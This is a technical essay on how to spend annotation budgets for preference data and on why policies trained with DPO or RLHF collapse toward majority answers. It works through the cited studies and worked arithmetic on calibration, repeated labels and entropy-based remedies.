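Suppose the budget pays for 12,000 labels. The developer could label 12,000 prompts once, label 4,000 prompts three times, or label 11,000 prompts once and then get a second person's label on 1,000 of them.

For average calibration, single labels are the best choice. Take a pool of similar prompts with an average split *p*, and let *v* be the variance of the true splits around that average. If the developer buys *N* labels and puts *r* on each prompt, the estimated average has a variance of

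$$\frac{p(1-p)+(r-1)\,v}{N}$$

When every prompt splits 60:40, *v* is 0 and repeated labels do no harm. When half the prompts split 90:10 and half 30:70, *v* is 0.09, and collecting three labels per prompt raises the numerator from 0.24 to 0.42. The 12,000 labels then carry only as much information as about 6,900 labels on separate prompts, because labels on the same prompt partly repeat each other. Covering more prompts also improves accuracy.

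This assumes that new prompts are free. If preparing a prompt and its answers costs five times as much as a label, about three labels per prompt give the most precise average in the mixed pool.

Measuring *v* requires repeats, but second labels on 1,000 random prompts are enough, as calculated earlier, and they use only 8% of the budget.

Identifying which individual prompts divide people is far more expensive. With three labels each, a prompt that splits people 60:40 looks unanimous 28% of the time, and one that splits them 90:10 looks disputed 27% of the time. Even ten labels leave a standard error of 15 percentage points on a 60:40 split. A developer can't afford that many labels for every prompt, so a model has to learn what disputed prompts have in common from a smaller set of prompts labeled repeatedly.

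### When labels have a right answer

The traditional way to find careless workers is to collect several labels for each example and see who often disagrees with the rest. *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) compares each worker with a model instead. Its algorithm trains a classifier on the raw labels and counts how often each worker's labels match the classifier's predictions. It then retrains the classifier, weighting each label by the worker's estimated reliability. Two rounds are enough. With two equally common classes, a label from someone who is right 90% of the time counts as 0.9 of a vote for the chosen class and 0.1 for the other, while a label from someone who guesses counts as half a vote for each.

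For a fixed number of labels, they prove a bound on the classifier's extra error that is proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt r}{1-2\beta_r}$$

where β_r is the average weight that *r* labels leave on the wrong class. More labels per example reduce β_r, but √*r* grows because there are fewer examples. Ignoring errors in the estimated reliabilities, the factor takes these values (lower is better):

| Workers' accuracy | One label per example | Three labels per example |
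|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.56 | 1.93 |
| 82.5% | 2.37 | 2.38 |
| 70% | 6.25 | 4.67 |

Labelling once is therefore the best strategy when workers are right at least 82.5% of the time.

In the experiments, single labels still gave the best results well below that threshold. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Khetan and colleagues simulated workers of whom a fifth were always right and the rest guessed. Average accuracy was only 28%, yet one label per image gave the lowest error. A conventional method, which estimates workers' reliability only from their disagreements with each other, did better with five labels per image than with one. On ImageNet, a larger photograph collection, they kept the total at 1.2 million simulated labels and compared one to nine labels per image, and one was again best.

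They also used MS-COCO, a set of photographs in which real workers had marked which of 80 kinds of object were present. With a budget of 35,000 annotations, labelling each image once beat every higher number of labels per image they tried, up to seven. When they used all of the roughly nine annotations on every training image, their algorithm reached an F1 score of 0.451, against 0.433 for majority voting and 0.512 for training on the final, corrected labels.

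This method doesn't suit preferences well. Someone with a minority taste often disagrees with the model, just as a careless worker does, so the algorithm would give that person's labels less weight and shift a 60:40 split towards the majority.

In *Clean or Annotate*, Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021) tested strategies for spending a budget of 12,000 labels on four language tasks. In the third strategy, they labeled 10,000 examples once and trained a model on them, then bought two more labels for each of the 1,000 examples with the highest training loss and kept the majority label. The scores are averages over three language models, or two for question answering.

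| Task | 12,000 labelled once | 4,000 labelled three times, merged by vote | 10,000 labelled once, 1,000 relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting offensive text | 81.5 | 80.4 | 81.6 |
| Judging whether one sentence implies another | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.1 |
| Sentiment | 61.3 | 59.8 | 62.0 |
| Question answering | 28.6 | 26.9 | 29.2 |

Single labels beat three merged labels for every task and model. Part of the gap may come from merging, which discards minority votes, rather than from the smaller number of examples.

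The advantage of relabelling over plain single labels is less certain. Most of the gains were smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was about 0.5 on the first two tasks, 1.5 on sentiment and 4.5 on question answering. But the choice of which examples to relabel did matter. With one of the models, relabelling high-loss examples gave 57.4 on sentiment, compared with 55.8 for relabelling random ones and 57.2 for no relabelling. In a further test on sentiment, the best division of the budget was 8,000 examples with 2,000 relabelled.

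This strategy would bias preference data. Once a model has learned that the ready-to-send message usually wins on prompts like the flatmate one, the labels for the advice have the highest loss. If two more people judge each of those prompts, both will choose the message 36% of the time and outvote the original label. The message's share of the labels would rise from 60% to 74%. Entering all three people's labels separately would keep it at 60%.

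### When the target is the split itself

Repeated labels seem more valuable when the model has to predict how people's answers will split. Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021), in *Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation*, studied natural language inference, where people say whether one sentence implies, contradicts or leaves open another. They compared two training sets with the same total number of labels. One had a single label per example, and the other had ten labels on each of 500 examples and a single label on each of the rest. With the mixed set, the model trained on the single-label examples first. They tested on ChaosNLI, which has 100 labels per example, and used KL divergence to measure how far the model's predictions were from people's labels.

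| Labels bought | KL divergence | Accuracy against the 100-person majority |
|---|---|---|
| 150,000 single | 0.572 | 57.8% |
| 145,000 single, 500 examples with ten | 0.216 | 64.6% |
| 6,000 single | 0.753 | 52.6% |
| 1,000 single, 500 examples with ten | 0.414 | 53.1% |

With the larger budget, moving about 3% of the labels cut the divergence by more than half. Shuffling the two kinds of example together helped less, leaving a divergence of 0.370, because there were only 500 repeated examples among 145,000. Whether the repeated examples had five, ten or 20 labels made no meaningful difference.

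Temperature scaling, which needs no extra training labels, achieved part of this gain. In a run with more single labels, it reduced the divergence from 0.799 to 0.324, compared with 0.180 for training on the repeated labels. But it made the model unsure about examples people agree on, while training on the repeated labels produced a realistic mixture of confident and unsure predictions.

However, the repeated labels came from ChaosNLI, like the test examples, while the single labels came from older datasets whose annotators seem to have judged differently. One example asks whether a woman wearing headphones on a bench is listening to music. Three of the original five annotators said the description implied it, but only seven of the 100 later ones did. Chance would almost never produce such a gap. In the run with more single labels, training on the repeated labels raised accuracy against the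 new annotators' majority label from 60.4% to 69.1% but lowered it against the original annotators' majority label from 67.0% to 64.6%. Some of the benefit must therefore come from learning how the new annotators judge, and 5,000 single labels from them might have provided much of it.

### Evidence from preference data

The experiment by Li and colleagues described earlier is the closest comparison on preferences between chatbot answers. A judge trained on 50,000 prompts with one simulated label each did better than one trained on 5,000 prompts with ten each, though the training methods also differed.

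Search offers a cleaner test of the same choice, though the labels are for relevance rather than preference. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) fixes the total number of relevant passages that a language model may label. Labelling one passage for every query gave better rankings than labelling two for half the queries, three for a third or four for a quarter. The paper recommends covering many queries when people do the labelling, and also adding more labels per query when a cheap model does it.

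Selecting pairs carefully may matter more than whether the budget buys more prompts or more labels per prompt. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of an earlier version of the dataset, outperformed the best previous open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. Fewer than 20 people labelled pairs by hand, and each pair took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70.

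Using repeat labels to filter out pairs that annotators disagree on makes calibration worse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a practitioners' handbook, suggests paying three annotators per pair, at $2–5 per comparison, and discarding pairs with less than 70% agreement. With three votes, that removes every 2–1 result. If annotators favor the first answer 60:40, this rule would discard 72% of pairs, and the first answer would win 77% of the rest. The developer would pay three times as much per pair for labels that overstate the majority's share, when one label per pair would have shown it correctly.

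### Strength, ties and repeated questions

A strength rating records how much an annotator prefers one response to another, and it takes only one more click than a plain choice. In the Pell Grant example, it could show that the students who want the information care far more than those who find it a nuisance. But annotators may use different ratings for the same strength of preference, so those who favour the ends of the scale gain influence. A developer can reduce this bias by comparing each rating only with others from the same annotator. *ResponseRank* includes a version that groups MultiPref's comparisons by annotator, which works only if each of the 227 annotators has labelled enough of them.

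*SoliReward* (2025), which concerns reward models for generated video, notes that annotators who score items one at a time are inconsistent near the boundary between neighbouring grades, such as 3 and 4. Yes-or-no checklists are more reliable, with about 89% agreement in one earlier project, but they can't rank answers that pass the same checks. Forced choices between two answers are noisy when the answers are about equally good.

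A "no preference" button reduces that last kind of noise and can save money. Suppose that 40% of people don't mind which answer they get and pick at random when forced to choose, and that A wins 60% of forced choices. With answers coded as +1, −1 and 0, as before, a forced choice has a variance of 0.96, and a choice with the button has a variance of 0.56. The average preference is the same, so 58 labels with the button are as informative about it as 100 without. If tired annotators press the button to avoid thinking, the saving disappears and people seem more indifferent than they are.

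Asking one person the same question twice uses a label that could have gone to a new prompt, but it helps the developer separate lasting differences between people from wavering. The cheapest design collects two labels from one person and one from another on each prompt. With the same coding, the product of the first person's two labels, minus the product of one of them and the other person's label, equals the persistent disagreement, τ, on average. With 1,000 such prompts, the standard error is at most about 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is precise enough to describe a whole dataset, but the estimate is useless for a single prompt. The repeat question should come days later, when people are less likely to remember their first answer.

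### Recording who gave each label

Storing an annotator number with each label costs almost nothing and shows which labels came from the same person, though it creates a privacy risk. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) study how much these links help a developer who wants to maximise average reward. They divide users into types and average how much each type values an answer. They assume that each person chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model, so people who see a larger difference in value between two answers choose more consistently.

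The Pell Grant example showed that anonymous labels can't reveal this average. They can also make a compromise look best when other options have a higher average value. Suppose a third of users value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third value short at 4, medium at 1 and long at 0, and the rest value medium at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each have an average value of 1.33, and medium ones have an average of 1. But medium wins 50.3% of comparisons against each of the others, so a reward model trained on those comparisons ranks it first.

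The error arises because the logistic function is curved. If *m* is the average margin across users and *V* is its variance, the share of people who choose the first answer is approximately

$$\sigma(m)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(m)\,V$$

DPO and ordinary reward models leave out the second term. Suppose half the users have a margin of 2 in favour of A and the other half have a margin of 0. The average margin is 1, but only 69% of people choose A, so a Bradley–Terry model would estimate a margin of 0.80. With the second term and the true *V* of 1, the estimate is 1.03.

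Estimating *V* requires two labels from each person. Shirali and colleagues train a second model to predict the joint probability of two labels from the same person. The labels can concern different prompts, so nobody has to answer the same question twice. But to obtain *V* for a pair, the developer must apply this model to the same pair judged twice. The training data may not contain such cases, and the result then depends on how well the model generalises.

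Minimal information improves the estimate of average reward but doesn't make it exact. The correction was tested only in an artificial problem with 40 prompts and 40 possible answers. There, ordinary DPO favoured compromise answers, while the corrected version favoured the ones with the highest average reward.

Exact recovery is possible if every type of user labels every pair. For each type, the odds of choosing A over B are the exponential of its margin, so multiplying across types gives

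$$\log\frac{P(\text{all choose A})}{P(\text{all choose B})}=\sum_u m_u$$

where *m_u* is the margin of type *u*. Dividing by the number of types gives the average margin. In the example with margins of 2 and 0, both types choose A 44% of the time and both choose B 6% of the time, and the log of that ratio is 2, twice the average. The other half of the pairs end in disagreement, and the method discards them. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, every consistent loss of this kind must do the same. They suggest training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, which uses all the labels but requires knowing everyone's type.

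The unanimous-label method was tested on Anthropic's HH-RLHF prompts with three simulated annotator types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Agreement with the true average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for a reward model and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. Each pair was resampled until all three types agreed, so the method and its baseline didn't have equal budgets.

Under the theory, consistent choices also indicate a strong preference, so a person who always chooses the slightly better answer would seem to care a great deal about the difference.

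Linked labels can also help a developer judge users' attention without asking them anything twice. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing chatbot users one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. If attentive users prefer the stronger model with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η prefers it with probability

$$\tfrac12+\eta\big(\mu-\tfrac12\big)$$

An attentive user might choose the stronger model 70% of the time, and a careless user 50%. After 25 comparisons the standard error is about ten points, which is barely small enough to tell them apart. The developer must also know μ, the rate at which an attentive user chooses the stronger model, because a fully attentive user with μ = 0.6 and a user who pays attention 20% of the time with μ = 1 both choose it 60% of the time. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ by having experts label a few dozen examples.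 A user who sincerely prefers the weaker model's style would still look careless, and filtering would remove that user's labels.

Even models that try to predict each annotator individually make larger errors for people who often disagree with others. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) found this in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* when they tested 15 such algorithms on 46 datasets of text ratings. They found no significant sign that errors were larger for annotators who had given fewer labels. Buying more labels from the same dissenting people may therefore not be enough to predict them well.

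### Probabilities from an AI judge

An AI judge can give the probability that one response is better, rather than just picking one as a person does. Training on that probability works like training on a vote share, so the loss for each pair is lowest at a finite reward margin, even for a reward model that memorises the data.

For a single prompt, a rough probability from an AI judge can be worth several human labels. On a 60:40 prompt, one person's label has a mean squared error of 0.24 as an estimate of the split, and the average of six people's labels has an error of 0.04. An AI probability that is typically 20 points off also has an error of 0.04, and it is much cheaper. Human labels are better for estimating the average split over many prompts. The average of 1,000 people's labels on similar prompts is typically within two points of the truth, but if the AI judge's probabilities are 20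 points too high for the more detailed answer on every prompt, their average is also 20 points too high.

Using several judges helps only if their biases differ. In *TaP* (2025), at least five language models compare each pair, scoring both answers on relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness. The answer with the higher overall score is labeled as preferred, so the label doesn't show how much the models disagreed. Recording the share of models that preferred each answer would keep that information, but it would describe disagreement among models, not users.

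A small number of human labels can also train a classifier that labels more pairs. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) uses 500 labels from HH-RLHF to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, and then labels other pairs with it. Policies trained with DPO on the probe's labels beat their starting model about as often as policies trained on somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 of the original labels. This suggests that the probe's choices of the better response are useful for training, but it doesn't test whether the probe's probabilities match the share of people who prefer each response.

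For calibration, a developer could buy an AI judge's probabilities for every prompt and one human label per prompt for a random subset, then use the human labels to correct the judge's overall confidence. This wouldn't remove biases that vary by type of prompt.

### Buying comparisons between different answers

More labels can't reveal a preference for a kind of answer that never appears in the comparisons. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, showed 15,000 people in five countries chatbot answers written to differ along two dimensions from the World Values Survey: traditional to secular values, and survival (an emphasis on economic and physical security) to self-expression. Preferences varied widely in every country. But the answers that 21 language models gave in English were almost all secular and self-expressive, and matched only 41%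 of people's preference scores.

Developers usually get candidate answers by sampling the same model several times. On average across models, sets of four answers sampled this way included a traditional one 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. Asking a model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%. The researchers call this negatively correlated sampling, because each answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

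One experiment tested how the variety of candidate answers affects learning. It used prompts from the PRISM dataset and three sets of candidates: independent samples from one model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and varied answers from one model. A GPT-4o judge chose the answer closer to a given value, and Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters were trained on these choices using several methods, including DPO. Models trained on independent samples beat the original Llama models at expressing the value only slightly more often than chance, while those trained on varied candidates won about 70–90% of the time.

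The same judge chose the training labels and scored the results, so this experiment doesn't show that people would notice the change. It also trains towards one value at a time, which is easier than learning how a population divides between values. But the number and source of the labels were similar in all three cases, so the choice of candidates probably caused the difference.

The researchers used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset, in which annotators choose among three varied answers and one default answer from Llama. It contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66% of them are not in English. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM. Annotators explained 44% of their choices in words and were paid $28 to $90 an hour.

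At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Those judgements make up at least 11% of the dataset, so its design resembles the mixed strategy of covering many prompts and labelling a subset of them repeatedly. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 already had several labels per item, although Zhang, Milli and colleagues call this the first preference dataset in which annotators overlap on prompts. It is new in having ten or more people judge each of thousands of prompts, with varied answers and annotator identities.

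Varied candidate answers can also change the ranking a reward model learns, because an answer's score depends on which answers it is compared with. Shirali and colleagues estimated how much people valued the options in 1,519 survey questions, then varied how often each option appeared in comparisons. This could change the ranking in 306 questions and the top choice in 136. A developer who adds rare kinds of answer should therefore check the reward model on the answers the policy produces.

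### Choosing which prompts to label next

Active learning uses the current model to decide which labels to buy. A common rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the pair with the smallest predicted margin. D-optimal design picks the pair that most reduces overall uncertainty about the model's parameters. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, combine the two ideas by choosing the pair with the largest value of

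$$D-|\hat m|$$

where *m̂* is the estimated margin and *D* is half the width of its confidence interval. For example, take three pairs with margins of 3 ± 2, 0.1 ± 0.3 and 0.5 ± 1. The first has the widest interval, but its winner is already clear. The second has the smallest margin, but little uncertainty remains. The rule picks the third, whose interval extends furthest past zero.

They compared this rule with random selection, uncertainty sampling, D-optimal design and two other methods on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Over 50 runs in which they bought 50 labels at a time, the rule consistently gave the most accurate reward model. They also used the reward models to choose the best of eight answers to 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models, acting as judges, favoured the new rule over all five alternatives on average, although some of the confidence intervals included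 zero. *Reviving The Classics* (2025), which compares eight selection methods on three language models, likewise finds that its proposed methods do better when developers buy labels in small batches.

The simpler rule, uncertainty sampling, can do much worse than random selection. It did so in a test with 100 artificial pairs, where it used most of its labels on a group of close pairs that all differed in the same way and learned little about the other pairs.

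Zhao and Jun trained only a final scoring layer on a frozen 2-billion-parameter model, so the gains may differ when the whole reward model is trained. Each real pair also had one fixed label, so their experiments show which new pairs to label, but not whether it would be worth buying a second person's label for a pair that already has one.

The rule is meant to identify the winner of every pair, which also makes it a poor guide to calibration. Once the labels show that between 60% and 95% of people prefer an answer, the winner is clear and labeling stops, although the split is still very uncertain. The number of labels needed to identify the winner of a close pair grows with the inverse square of its margin, so a prompt that divides people almost evenly can use a large part of the budget.

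There is less evidence that choosing carefully which prompts get several labels helps. Chen, Yu and Bowman found that targeting mattered when the aim was to correct mistakes. Zhang, Gong and Choi compared choosing the hardest, easiest, most ambiguous or random examples for repeated labelling. The easiest helped least, but the differences were small. Random choice also lets a developer check the model's confident predictions. Relabelling only the prompts with small margins measures calibration on those prompts alone, so large errors among the confident predictions will go unnoticed.

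## Does a policy trained on the reward model collapse to one answer?

A policy can give nearly the same answer every time even if its reward model has learned exactly how people's preferences are split. The usual training objective raises the population's odds to the power 1/β, and developers use small values of β, so the policy almost always gives the answer that a modest majority prefers.

### How a 60:40 split becomes 98:2

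Suppose the reward model gives the flatmate prompt the correct margin, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Dividing the optimal-policy formula for A by the same formula for B cancels Z(x) and leaves

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

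If the reference policy gives both answers equally often, the policy's odds are the population's odds raised to the power 1/β. With β = 0.1, the odds of 1.5 become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the policy gives answer A 98.3% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves an equivalent result for reinforcement learning and DPO, and puts the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1.

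| Population split | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51:49 | 51% | 52% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 60:40 | 60% | 69.2% | 98.3% | over 99.9999% |
| 80:20 | 80% | 94.1% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Sampling an answer from the policy at β = 0.1 is like holding a vote among ten randomly chosen users and repeating it with new users until all ten agree. All ten choose A with probability *p*¹⁰ and B with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰, and the ratio of these probabilities is the policy's odds of A over B.

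The table applies to scores on the log-odds scale. If a developer rescales them, the same β has a different effect. The table also describes the optimum, which real training may not reach.

### Adding the reward model's own error

An overconfident reward model makes the policy more extreme and also causes a different kind of mistake. Suppose the reward model has memorised the flatmate prompt's single label and predicts it with 99% confidence, which is a margin of 4.6 for or against A. The table gives the share of the policy's answers that are A, again with a reference policy that gives both answers equally often.

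| What the reward model learned | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The true split (margin 0.41) | 60% | 98.3% |
| One label for A (margin 4.6) | 99% | almost 100% |
| One label for B (margin −4.6) | 1% | almost 0% |

The first row shows the effect of amplification alone, and the first column shows the effect of the reward model's error alone. Amplifying a correct margin always shifts the policy towards the majority answer. When the reward model has memorised a label, the policy settles on the answer chosen by the one person who judged the prompt, which is the less popular answer 40% of the time.

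Memorised labels can make a collapsed policy look diverse. Suppose a policy trained with β = 0.1 answers each of the 1,000 prompts about awkward news once, and each prompt has a 60:40 split. If the reward model learned the correct margin, the policy will send the ready-made message about 983 times. If the reward model memorised the labels, the policy will send the message about 600 times and give advice about 400 times, which appears to match the population. But asking any one of those prompts again would produce the same kind of answer, so a developer has to sample each prompt repeatedly to detect the collapse.

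A larger β can offset overconfidence but can't change which answer a memorised label favours. Raising β to about 11 would turn a margin of 4.6 back into a 60:40 split. It would also turn a margin of −4.6 into 40:60, so the policy would still favour the less popular answer on prompts labelled B.

### Collapse that comes from the reference policy

Setting β to 1 preserves the split only if the reference policy gives both answers equally often. If it gives A once for every 99 times it gives B, the population's odds of 1.5 in favor of A become 1.5/99, and the trained policy gives A 1.5% of the time although most people prefer it. Xiao, Li and colleagues introduced the term "preference collapse" in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) for the extreme case, in which a policy practically ignores a minority's preferences. They stress that this can happen even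 when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly.

To see how strongly reference policies favor some responses over others, Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and from OPT-1.3B, a smaller language model, and compared their probabilities. One response was usually far more likely than the other, while the reward model's predictions were more evenly spread. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because a text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or word fragments). If each token has a probability of about one half, a response that is 20 tokens longer is about a million times less likely.

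Comparing the probabilities of two exact texts overstates how far a policy has collapsed to one kind of answer. A policy could give a ready-made message half the time and advice the other half, but word the advice in so many ways that each version is far less likely than a typical message. The comparison would then suggest a collapse that users wouldn't notice.

Xiao and colleagues' remedy is to find a penalty that makes the policy match the reward model's probabilities. For answers with scores *r_i* and probabilities π_i, they maximise

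$$\sum_i \pi_i\big(r_i+R(\pi_i)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i\pi_i=1$$

and look for a function *R* whose optimum makes each π_i proportional to exp(*r_i*). At that optimum, *r_i* equals log π_i plus a constant. Putting this into the condition for a maximum gives

$$R(\pi)+\pi R'(\pi)=-\log\pi+\text{constant}$$

The solution is *R*(π) = −log π, plus terms that don't affect the optimum. The average of −log π over the policy's answers is the entropy, which measures how spread out the answers are. The preference-matching policy therefore maximises reward plus entropy, with a weight of exactly 1 on the entropy and no reference policy in the objective. If two answers have a reward margin of 0.41, the optimal policy chooses between them 60:40.

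This objective worked badly on real text. Xiao and colleagues measured perplexity, which is low when a policy assigns high probability to its own text, and treated low perplexity as a sign of fluent writing. OPT-1.3B's perplexity was 2,344 with preference matching and about 7 with the KL penalty. They attribute the failure to the huge number of meaningless texts, some of which the reward model may score too highly. Even accurate scores might not prevent it. If 100 nonsensical answers each lose to A by 99:1, a policy that matches those odds gives each of them 1/99 as often as A, and together they make up slightly more than half of its output.

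The researchers therefore used a conditional version, which applies the entropy term only where the reference policy's probability exceeds a threshold and keeps the ordinary KL penalty elsewhere. They trained both models on HH-RLHF and measured the average KL divergence between the policy's odds and the reward model's odds for pairs of responses. These are the results for β = 1, with thresholds of 0.3 for Llama and 0.5 for OPT.

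| Policy | Divergence from reward model | Perplexity | Entropy | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, KL penalty | 2.23 | 4.82 | 1.05 | 108 |
| Llama-2-7B, conditional preference matching | 1.57 | 5.64 | 0.79 | 254 |
| OPT-1.3B, KL penalty | 1.17 | 6.64 | 1.84 | 89 |
| OPT-1.3B, conditional preference matching | 0.89 | 6.78 | 1.57 | 241 |

The policies matched the reward model better, but their answers became less diverse by the entropy measure and more than twice as long. The match was still poor. A divergence of 1.57 is about what a policy would have if it gave the less popular answer 99% of the time on a prompt that the reward model splits 80:20. The largest improvement the paper reports, 41% for OPT-1.3B, is at β = 0.1. That experiment divides the scores by β before the comparison, so the target is the reward model's odds raised to the tenth power.

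Preference matching can't correct an overconfident reward model either. If the model has learned from one label to predict a 99:1 preference between two answers, a policy that matches that prediction perfectly will give the less preferred answer 1% of the time.

### Separating diversity from loyalty to the reference policy

The KL penalty combines two quantities, which Slocum and colleagues separate in a method called Soft Preference Learning:

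$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=-H(\pi)+H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

*H*(π) is the policy's entropy. The cross-entropy *H*(π, π_ref) is high when the policy writes text that the reference policy finds unlikely. Ordinary training gives both the weight β. Soft Preference Learning gives the entropy its own weight, α:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]+\alpha H(\pi)-\beta H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

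The odds of A over B at the optimum are then

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\right)^{\beta/\alpha}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

Setting α = β gives the standard result, and setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives Xiao and colleagues' preference matching. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the population's odds are unchanged and the reference policy's odds are replaced by their tenth root. A reference policy that favours B by 99:1 then contributes odds of only 1.6:1, and the trained policy gives A 49% of the time, compared with 1.5% under an ordinary KL penalty with β = 1.

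The same tenth root weakens the reference policy's protection against nonsense. If the reference policy makes one text a million times less likely than another, the tenth root reduces that factor to about four. Slocum and colleagues found that quality began to drop at high values of α and that values between β and 1 gave the best results, so in practice they gave up some proportionality.

They also derived a version of DPO, with the loss

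$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

For a pair with one label, this loss still falls whenever the winner becomes more likely relative to the loser. The method reduces amplification when what the policy learns from one prompt carries over to similar prompts, but it doesn't stop the policy from memorising labels.

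At its optimum, Soft Preference Learning is equivalent to applying a temperature of α/β to a DPO policy's distribution over whole texts, which keeps the texts in the same order of probability. Developers usually apply temperature to each token instead. Raising it flattens the distribution at every step, so small errors can accumulate. If a higher temperature adds a 1% chance of a nonsensical token at each step, 87% of 200-token answers will contain at least one.

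Slocum and colleagues compared the two approaches by training Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF with β = 0.1 and α/β between 1 and 11. In one example, they asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a family member. The DPO policy tended to give the doctor the same name, and at a token temperature of 1.4 its stories contained strings of non-words. With α/β = 2, the stories varied more and contained far fewer non-words.

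In the main test, the policies generated 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. The researchers plotted three measures of diversity against three of quality. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than token temperature in all nine combinations, and in six it also beat three sampling methods that exclude unlikely tokens. AI judges produced several of these measures. The content-diversity score sometimes fell for the least coherent text, so that score is noisy at high temperatures.

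Diversity also helped on hard problems when the policy had many attempts. Slocum and colleagues trained another Mistral model on UltraFeedback and sampled 128 solutions to each of 200 problems from two mathematics datasets. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hard problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, Soft Preference Learning solved 10% more than DPO with 128 attempts, and needed only 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128. With a single attempt, DPO was usually better because it concentrates on the solution most likely to be right.

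On multiple-choice questions, DPO made the model's calibration worse than it was before preference training, and higher values of α improved calibration at similar accuracy. Calibration here means how well the model's confidence matches how often it is correct. Testing for proportional representation would instead require comparing a policy's answers with a measured population split.

### A set of reward models that votes like the population

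*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* avoids the problem by training several policies. It replaces the single reward model with a weighted set of them, each of which votes for the answer it scores higher. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* calls a set pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the weighted share of votes equals the share of annotators who prefer that answer. With *w_j* as the weight of reward model *j*, the predicted share is

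$$\hat p(x,A,B)=\sum_j w_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,A)>r_j(x,B)\big]$$

and a set is ε-calibrated if the average squared difference between this and the true share is at most ε.

In the three-answer version of the flatmate prompt, 60% of users rank the answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. No single Bradley–Terry model fits the resulting pairwise splits, but a set of two reward models, one for each ranking, fits them exactly when weighted 0.6 and 0.4.

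A developer then trains one policy on each reward model. The system can show users an answer from every policy, let each user choose a policy, or pick one at random according to the weights. With random choice, 60% of users would get the message and 40% the advice even if each policy collapsed to a single answer, so the minority answer would no longer disappear.

The theory shows that a small set of reward models is enough. Suppose we draw *k* annotators at random and give each an equally weighted reward model that reproduces that person's preferences. If a fraction *p* of all annotators prefer one response in a pair, the expected squared error of the models' vote share is *p*(1 − *p*)/*k*, which is at most 1/(4*k*). At least one set must do as well as the average, so some set of 25 reward models has a mean squared error across pairs of at most 0.01, which is a typical error of at most ten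 percentage points. The number of models needed for a given accuracy doesn't grow with the number of prompts or annotators.

A perfectly calibrated set can be proven to exist, but the paper shows that finding one is NP-hard, even for one prompt with exactly known splits. This means that no efficient general method is likely to exist.

Another theorem limits the weight of extreme reward models in a nearly calibrated set. Models that disagree with annotators more than *c* times as often as the best possible model, plus a small allowance, hold at most 1/(*c* − 1) of the weight. This guarantee is weak when people are deeply divided. If the best model disagrees with a quarter of judgements, models that disagree with more than three quarters could still hold up to half the weight.

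If *n* annotators judge each pair, the expected training loss, which is the squared error against their observed votes, equals the true calibration error plus a constant that is the same for every set of reward models. This holds for *n* = 1, so the loss identifies the best set on average even with single-label data. However, the experiments used several labels per pair, and a flexible set could memorise single labels just as one reward model can.

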